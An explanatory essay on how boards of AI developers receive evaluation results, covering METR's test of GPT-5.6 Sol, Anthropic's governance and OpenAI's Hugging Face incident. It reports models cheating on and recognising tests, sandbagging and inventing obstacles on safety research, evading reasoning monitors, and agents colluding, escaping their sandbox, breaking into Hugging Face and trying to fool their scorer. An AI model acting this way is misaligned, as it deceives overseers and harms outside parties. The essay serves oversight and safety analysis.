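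The board wording is invented, but the comparisons with Opus 4.6 and with seven working weeks come from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Directors who read the first version would probably move on to the next item. The second might prompt somebody to ask how a margin of error can extend to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The third could stop a launch. Management could present the most comfortable figure without manipulating anything, because the evaluator's standard method produces it.

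METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That conclusion would have been the most useful thing to give a board, provided the board paper made clear that it was a judgement and that some of the evidence came from OpenAI. METR also warned against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review the post and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

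Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the test is for. If a customer wants to know whether Sol can be trusted with a week's programming, counting it as failure seems right. For a board worried about dangerous abilities, the standard method probably scores Sol too low. A model that can extract hidden files from a test has shown a skill that would help it attack a real system, and a score of zero also leaves open whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

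### Models that recognise a test

METR also noticed Sol reasoning about the test environment. Researchers at OpenAI had already traced how a similar habit developed in o3, a model the company released in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI described how they had tested versions of o3 from one stretch of training, before any safety training. They used scenarios from the evaluators at Apollo Research that tempt a model to lie, cheat or hide its abilities, and counted how often o3's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stretch, even though the training had not included any such scenarios.

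The study looked closely at only one training run, though OpenAI reports that later runs also produced more reasoning about scoring and oversight. It also counted only what the model wrote down. When researchers asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it hardly improved over the same period, so it seems to have become more likely to bring up testing but no better at spotting tests. On tests of ability, such as hard engineering tasks, the model never mentioned alignment tests. The result therefore casts more doubt on scores for honesty or obedience than on the cyberattack score in a board paper.

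A good test result can be hard to interpret. In one of the scenarios, the model has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Between the end of this stretch of training and release, o3's rate of misbehaviour in the scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its written reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, though the figures would look like a success in a board paper.

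Models can recognise tests fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study whose authors include AISI staff, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each commercial developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to everyday behaviour, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The real conversations also came from public sources, which may differ from a developer's own traffic. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a model's awareness score beside its safety results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that claims about awareness can mislead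 unless they specify which kind the researchers measured.

Models sometimes behave worse when they know they are being tested, which directors may not expect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour in a test called "Respect warnings" with their behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Results depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed its purpose correctly. The rate was 22.8% in runs where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions and so ignored the warnings. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

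A board therefore needs to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, and in which direction, but developers rarely measure this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for this omission in the case of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated reviewers found signs that awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company reported the percentage but gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

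A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

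There is still reason to be careful with reports that models cheat less. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. The model may be more honest than Sol was in June. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. METR had already written in its report on Sol that it might worry more about future models that misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

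*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a recent case in which an outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. A board told of this refusal would know less than it wanted to, but it would not be misled by a false pass.

### Holding back on purpose

A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly in it, which researchers call sandbagging. In one OpenAI knowledge test, o3 learned that scoring above a certain level would stop its release. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs at the end of the training period that the researchers studied, and in 10.8% of runs in the released version, after safety training.

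This could matter to a board even if a model holds back only occasionally. Suppose the hypothetical model with the limit of 50 on practice break-ins can succeed at 55 of 100. If it deliberately fails one attempt in ten, it will score about 49 and pass. The scenario was artificial, because testers don't normally tell a model that a high score will keep it off the market. But developers publish safety frameworks that say roughly this, and a model's training data may include them.

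GPT-6 Astra is a less contrived case. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, relays OpenAI's account of what happened. When the model worked on safety research, OpenAI's researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

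Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought Astra might find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. That would be reassuring about the model's motives, but its test scores could still understate its abilities. Tests for dangerous abilities ask a model to attack networks or help with weapons, and a model that quietly holds back on suspicious-looking work could be expected to do the same on those tests. OpenAI's experiment did not cover such tests, so this is only a guess, but evaluators could check it.

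### An earlier version, or an older model

Developers keep training a model while others test it, so a report can be accurate about a version that nobody will use. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* covered AISI's first report, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A director with only the first report would have believed the second simulation was beyond Mythos Preview.

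The version of a model that is tested can also be more capable than the one released. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may publish a model's score some time after release, or skip the model entirely, because of limited capacity.

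Even a perfect test of the right version is out of date if the company has built a stronger model by the time directors meet. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company examining the claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave a best guess that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

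The August report may have been right when Anthropic wrote it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A director who relied on the August report at an October meeting would not have known about at least one of them. Anthropic's public estimate was also behind METR's. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its line. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

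### What a clear result is worth

Testing is still useful, but a negative result is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose, for illustration, that before testing, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the test finds nothing, there is still about a 15% chance that the model has the ability.

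By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.785 = 15.3%.

It may be easier to picture 1,000 models like this one, 300 of them dangerous.

| Test results | Dangerous models still in the group | Safe models still in the group | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Clear on one test | 120 | 665 | 15.3% |
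| Clear on two independent tests | 48 | 632 | 7.1% |
| Clear on two tests with the same blind spot | 120 | 665 | 15.3% |
| Clear on one test that detects 90% | 30 | 665 | 4.3% |

The green square in the board paper would have about a one in seven chance of being wrong. An independent repeat halves that risk only if the new test can catch what the old one missed. If both teams work under the same token limit, or if the model recognises both tests and holds back on both, the second result will be clear whenever the first was, so it adds no information. The directors would see two green squares and be reassured for no reason. A single test with much better elicitation would be more useful to them than two mediocre ones.

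In practice nobody knows the true detection rate, assumed here to be 60%. If the test detects only one dangerous model in five, finding nothing leaves the risk at 26.5%, only slightly lower than before the test. Evaluators could roughly estimate the rate by taking a model that was later found to have the ability and repeating the first, hurried test on it several times.

### Acting without proof

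Developers' answer to much of this is that they no longer wait for a test to prove a model dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that the company was "treating" all three models in the family, including Sol, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, when it still could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. If it had waited to confirm the rating, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker rules for three and a half weeks.

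A precautionary approach fits the arithmetic, since a board that required safeguards whenever the remaining risk was above 5% would require them after either one or two clear results. It also deals with weak elicitation, because evaluators who know they had too little time can say that they cannot rule the ability out.

A precautionary rating helps less when nobody suspects a problem, because a sandbagging model that scores far below the limit would not prompt anyone to say "cannot rule out". Someone also still has to decide how much doubt is enough. Anthropic made that decision differently in November when, days after METR's report, it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up research. thezvi objected that Anthropic could not say so with confidence. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but this was a close call on disputed evidence, the kind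 of case precautionary ratings are meant for.

Directors also learn less from a precautionary rating than from a measured one. "High" in a board paper could mean that the model succeeded at every test of dangerous abilities or that the evaluators ran out of time. The safeguards might be the same, but directors deciding whether to pay for another month of testing need to know which happened.

### Scores that are too high

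Some critics think tests are more likely to exaggerate what models can do than to understate it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains part of the gap. METR's tasks had to be ones that a computer could mark, with no other agents to deal with, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes, and a lot of real work doesn't meet those conditions.

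METR has accepted some of this. Its November update added more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. AISI ran its simulated attacks on small networks with no active defenders and the attacker already inside, so six successes in ten attempts do not imply the same success rate against a well-defended bank.

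The critics are probably right that a long time horizon does not make a model a reliable employee. Most companies would have no use for one that fails four times out of ten, but an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. A score that is too low is the more serious mistake, because it may put a dangerous model on the market, while one that is too high may delay a product for a few weeks. Boards should still want to know about both, because directors who have sat through several false alarms will pay less attention to the next warning.

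### What to ask for beside each score

Most of the facts that would protect directors from a misleading score are already in the evaluators' notes. A board could ask for these beside every score for a dangerous ability:

- the version that the evaluators tested, the date, and whether the company now has a stronger model;
- the time, computing and staff that went into elicitation, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped;
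- the hardest task in the test and how often the model solved it;
- how the scorers treated cheating, and what the score would have been otherwise;
- how often the model recognised the test, and how its behaviour differed when it did;
- the evaluators' own estimate of the chance that the test missed the ability, and whether any second test shares its weaknesses;
- the score that would have changed the decision, and when the company set it;
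- whether the rating is a finding or a precaution.

Measuring the effect of test awareness is the only item that requires extra experiments. The estimate of what the test missed will be rough, and evaluators may be reluctant to give a number, but a rough figure from the people who ran the test is better than a green square, which implies that the test missed nothing.

For the model that scored 31 on practice break-ins, the entry might read: "The release version, tested 2–9 June, can complete at least 31 of 100 practice break-ins, against a limit of 50 set in March. Two engineers spent a week on elicitation and expect a score well over 40 after another month. Nine of the failed attempts ran out of time. The model mentioned being tested in four transcripts, and we have not measured the effect. We think there is a one in four chance that it could pass 50." The figures are all invented. An entry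 this short would fit in any board paper, and a director who read it would probably ask for the extra month.

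## What Anthropic's directors and trustees receive since 2026

Anthropic's directors should see most of what such an entry contains, because the company sends them its specialists' full written assessment and other employees' criticism of it. They usually receive it after the chief executive has decided what to do. These rules come from the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The details below are from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

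The February rewrite made the directors' job harder. Earlier versions set out safeguards for each level of danger, and Anthropic promised to have them in place whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models, so it now writes an argument about whether the risks are acceptable. Part-time directors can check safeguards against a list, but to judge an argument they need to know the subject or have an adviser who does.

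### From the evaluators to the board

Anthropic makes this argument in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model that poses much greater risks than earlier reports described. For each model, Anthropic sets out the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. It also has to review safeguards that changed or lapsed since the last report, and safety goals it missed. Directors may learn most from this review, because it shows where management departed from what it had told them.

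A report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks outside experts for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.
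4. They promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the employees' comments.

OpenAI's published rules don't guarantee its Safety and Security Committee anything so specific. Anthropic's directors could learn in two ways that engineers expected the model that scored 31 on practice break-ins to score higher with another month. The report could say so, or, if it didn't, a colleague could object and the directors would read the objection. The policy lists employees' comments among the papers that go to the directors, but not what the outside experts wrote, which the executives also see.

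The first version of the policy had the board approve evaluations in advance, but Anthropic dropped this step in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. The board can still overrule the chief executive, but it would now have to reverse a decision he has already made.

The reports can also be out of date when a director needs them, because Anthropic does not have to produce one for each release. A report published on 31 March might describe the company's models as of 1 March. The next would not be due until the end of September, so a director reading the latest report on 29 September would learn about models as they were nearly seven months earlier. If the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would have grown about 2.8-fold in between.

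Anthropic fills part of this gap with separate analyses, which it publishes when it releases a significantly more capable model and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Because the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, a slow internal assessment delays the warning.

### Directors and trustees get different things

| | Board | Trust |
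|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports, with the executives' decision and employees' criticism | Receives them after approval | Receives them after approval |
| A report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Must approve it | Must approve it |
| Briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risks | None specified | Regular |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | No specific right to request one | Can request one, public or private |
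| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic consults it | Must approve them |
| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | None specified |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve them | Anthropic consults it |

The trustees' briefings, their right to request a review and their approval of reviewers all date from version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026. Anthropic wrote that this version "formalizes" the briefings, which suggests that trustees were already getting some. Under their 2023 agreement, trustees could ask for almost anything, but only if they knew it existed, so regular briefings should still help by telling them what to ask about.

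The board's quarterly updates cover every staff report of a breach, confirmed or not, while trustees would have to request these reports. Under the 2025 rules, the board was promised information only on substantial cases and overall trends.

The trustees' new rights are less secure than those from 2023, because the 2023 agreement is a contract, while the policy is a voluntary framework that the board only has to consult the trustees before changing. It is also unclear whether California's attorney general could enforce the policy, because Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents. The trustees' best protection is that they elect most of the directors, who would have to approve any change.

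### When approval and outside review become compulsory

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report themselves. The board and the Trust must both approve it if the decision to go ahead gives a major role to "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. The trustees, who had no comparable veto in 2023, could refuse to approve the report if Anthropic concluded that its new model could help a small team make a biological weapon but wanted to release it because two rival models could do the same.

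The rule covers the argument most open to abuse, since any company in a race can point to its rivals. Its weak point is the phrase "major role", because the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals is important enough. The executives who would rather not need approval will probably judge that first. But if they rely even partly on the argument, and think that the industry's overall risk is high, the report must include an analysis of competitors. A director who sees that analysis can ask why nobody sought the board's approval.

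Outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a model that, in Anthropic's judgement, has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that it does.

Trustees can therefore trigger the second condition but not the first. In July 2026 Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold, so that a model does not cross it if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. There is a reasonable case for this, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway acceleration. But the change also made compulsory review less likely, and the two executives who propose such changes are the ones whose reports the reviewers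 would check. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and so, in effect, that no outside review was compulsory.

Neither condition applies to the trustees' right to request a review. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic has to send them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. A review could arrive five weeks after the directors read the report, and a model could go on sale before then. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board and the Trust read a report, and may later require this.

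Anthropic gives a further reason for outside checks in its advice to the industry. Once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the work behind a risk assessment, and developers should consider that the systems might have manipulated the evidence. The directors could then receive a complete report, written in good faith, whose writers had been misled.

### What Anthropic admits, and what it leaves out

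Two weeks before the new rules took effect, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly work against the company's interests. Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. A director would learn that the finding was a judgement call and that the next such finding would probably be harder to make.

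The public received an "external-facing" version of that report. Anthropic may redact Risk Reports to obey the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers, or protect people's privacy. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to explain briefly why it was needed.

Directors and trustees get the unredacted report, so redactions affect them mainly by reducing the number of people who can check what they are told. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full text. The required minimum is now 200 employees, because some details are too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version misleads. Engineers who haven't read the full report cannot tell directors that something is missing from it.

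The company's clearest account of its own procedural failures is older. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short in the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the specified tests of autonomy with others without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
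- In one area, it had not designed the tests to show whether a model was a safe distance from a danger threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six, and it acknowledged the missing safety margin in its new policy. The third failure is the most serious for a board, because a director could have noticed it by reading the full internal report but not from the final score alone.

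### The board after the share sale

Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If a director wants to delay a model, these figures will come up often in the discussion.

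The board has seven seats, and the Trust fills four. According to loops, the Trust's directors in early October were Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The Trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore normally have won a three-to-three split over a launch, although the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

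Before the sale, investors with voting preferred shares chose Razavi, and if she did not approve certain new issues of stock, provisions protecting investors from dilution took effect. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, a general stockholder vote elects every director the Trust does not choose. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of that vote, so they can decide who fills these three seats.

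Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. If no majority agrees, the share generally follows the public stockholders' votes. The arrangement starts to end when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and the company takes the share back after a further 450 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

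The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million ordinary shares for Dario Amodei, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which weakens the worry that he would approve a Risk Report to protect his fortune, though his approval is still usually the decisive one.

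Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed. Both owe their seats to the Trust and neither works for the company, so the committee looks better placed than management to meet the White House Accord's requirement for independent oversight. Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, is also used to reading trial results and shelving products that fail. But neither man made his career in AI, whereas two members of OpenAI's committee, Kolter and Christiano, did.

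Management still has a strong position on the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who chairs it. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its independence rules, and the company has used the exemption to put her on the committee that nominates directors. A chair usually has a large say in the agenda, so she can influence how much time the board spends on a report her brother has approved. Hastings, the lead independent director, is the obvious person to request more time.

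### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as they hold their special share. By contrast, loops had found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trustees. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a law paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

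These accounts describe different stages, so they conflict less than they appear to. loops read the charter as it stood before the offering, when the Trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trustees and a supermajority of several classes of stockholder agreed. The prospectus then introduced Class E shares, which give employees a vote on "certain limited matters". The cover page does not list those matters, but changing the Trust could be one of them. Libnanews adds that the Trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough majority can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

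The evidence therefore favours Mowshowitz on the main point, that others can change the Trust against its will. It is weaker on who has to agree and how large a majority they need. If employees have a decisive vote, that is better than leaving the decision to investors, since staff are more likely to know whether the trustees are right about a danger. But many employees own stock and would lose money if the Trust kept delaying launches.

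### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

In both Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and the prospectus, the company puts AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. The people it has appointed mostly have other kinds of experience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four who were serving in late October:

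- Shah, the chair, who was once a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

Cuéllar, who joined in January, was no longer a trustee, and the fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put growing pressure on the company's governance.

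Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership makes that hard to dispute. None of the four members built a career on studying how AI models fail. Stubbs comes closest, because he can read a technical report and knows how to question measurements.

Anthropic's case is stronger if the trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge whether the company is keeping to its mission. Bernanke has overseen institutions that understood their own risks better than their supervisors did, and an AI specialist might be worse at choosing a chief executive's successor. The trustees can also now call on outside reviewers with the expertise they lack, but they still have to recognise when a Risk Report needs a second opinion. Appointing an evaluation specialist to the empty seat would meet most of this criticism with little downside.

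### The intrusions disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three unauthorised intrusions by Claude models. Directors and trustees needed to hear of them before the public did, but the policy did not guarantee this because it sets no general deadline for telling either body about an incident. The timing therefore depended largely on management's judgement.

The strictest duty is to notify the board promptly when Anthropic confirms a staff report that somebody broke the policy in a way that involved a material safety risk. A model can break into a computer system without any employee breaking the policy, so a break-in may not trigger this duty. The duty also does not extend to the trustees. The trustees should have heard about the break-in at their next briefing, since the briefings cover tests and safeguards, but briefings held "regularly" could be weekly or quarterly.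 The next Risk Report came out in August, after the disclosure.

The directors may still have heard promptly, since an executive who took the board seriously would have called Hastings the same day without needing a rule. Comparing when executives first learned of the intrusions with when they told the board would show how well the arrangements worked. The board's minutes, which Anthropic's new public stockholders can request under section 220, ought to record the second date. If the first mention is dated after 30 July, the directors learned of the intrusions no earlier than the public did.

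## What reached OpenAI's directors about the 2026 Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has published a detailed account of the break-in that its models carried out in July 2026. Outsiders can use it to work out which staff noticed something wrong, when they noticed, and what they decided. The account gives dates for alerts, repairs and messages to other companies, but not for any notice to a director.

### What the agents did

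That summer OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, each using software tools to pursue a task on its own over many steps. In ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, an agent has to break into a program through a known weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

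Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. Agents that were stuck left notes for others on an internal software server, found a way from there to the internet, and looked for help. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

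### From the first message to the announcement

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Sign that directors were told |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody | None |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet from environments that should have prevented it | At about this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None |
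| 27 June: a security tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test | None |
| 4–5 July: the agents' activity overloads the server, which fails | Responders discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. The leaders in charge of the response do not know about the message board | None |
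| 7 July: cyberattack tests resume, using a rebuilt server | Presumably the response team and the staff running the tests | None |
| 11–13 July: agents attack Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | None |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent has attacked it | Anyone following the news. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | None, though directors could read the announcement |
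| 19–20 July: a new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face | Security staff, then executives, who receive regular reports | None with a date |
| 21 July: OpenAI announces its agents' part in the attack | Everyone | The announcement itself |

No public evidence shows that OpenAI's directors were told of the attack before the announcement on 21 July, but they may have been. Companies normally warn their directors before such an announcement, and a phone call to Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, would have left no public trace. It is less clear what directors were told in the eight weeks before 20 July, when staff had seen several signs of trouble but had not connected them with harm outside the company. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies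 say*, and for several days OpenAI did not know that its agents were the subject of that report.

The most important row in the table is 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when responders saw the message board and let the test run. OpenAI describes this decision in the body of its 37-page technical report but omits it from the list of key events at the end, and the timeline in its shorter public summary skips from 26 June to 4 July. The omission may be innocent, since both lists are mainly about what the agents did. A director who read only the summary would have learned about the sighting in late May but not about the decision in June.

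### Why nobody joined up the signs

The people who responded on 5 July saw only a compromised server, which they rebuilt. They removed the credentials that the agents had shared, closed the flaw, and reported it on 6 July to JFrog, which makes the server software. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board, but agents had started a new one by 8 July.

The security problem was more or less over, but the agents' behaviour had not changed. The next batch faced the same impossible tasks and had the same habit of never giving up. A security engineer can tell whether a server is safe, but it takes someone who studies how models behave to see why it matters that agents are cooperating when they should have no means of contact. Nobody was required to bring in such a person. OpenAI admits that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident,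 so no single team was responsible for it.

OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents. They read models' written reasoning and already covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

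OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This fits the newspaper account of the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. If that account is right, management had accepted the risk of missing monitors, and directors could have judged that risk without technical knowledge, just by asking whether the monitors ran on the company's most dangerous tests.

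Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Nobody could have told the board about a sign that everyone had missed, but the on-call staff's advice on 27 June was a decision that somebody could have reported the same day.

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About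 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues differ from OpenAI, mainly in emphasis, on why the agents carried out the attack. In OpenAI's account, a main cause was that agents were looking for answers to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden text for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's summary also mentions this. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

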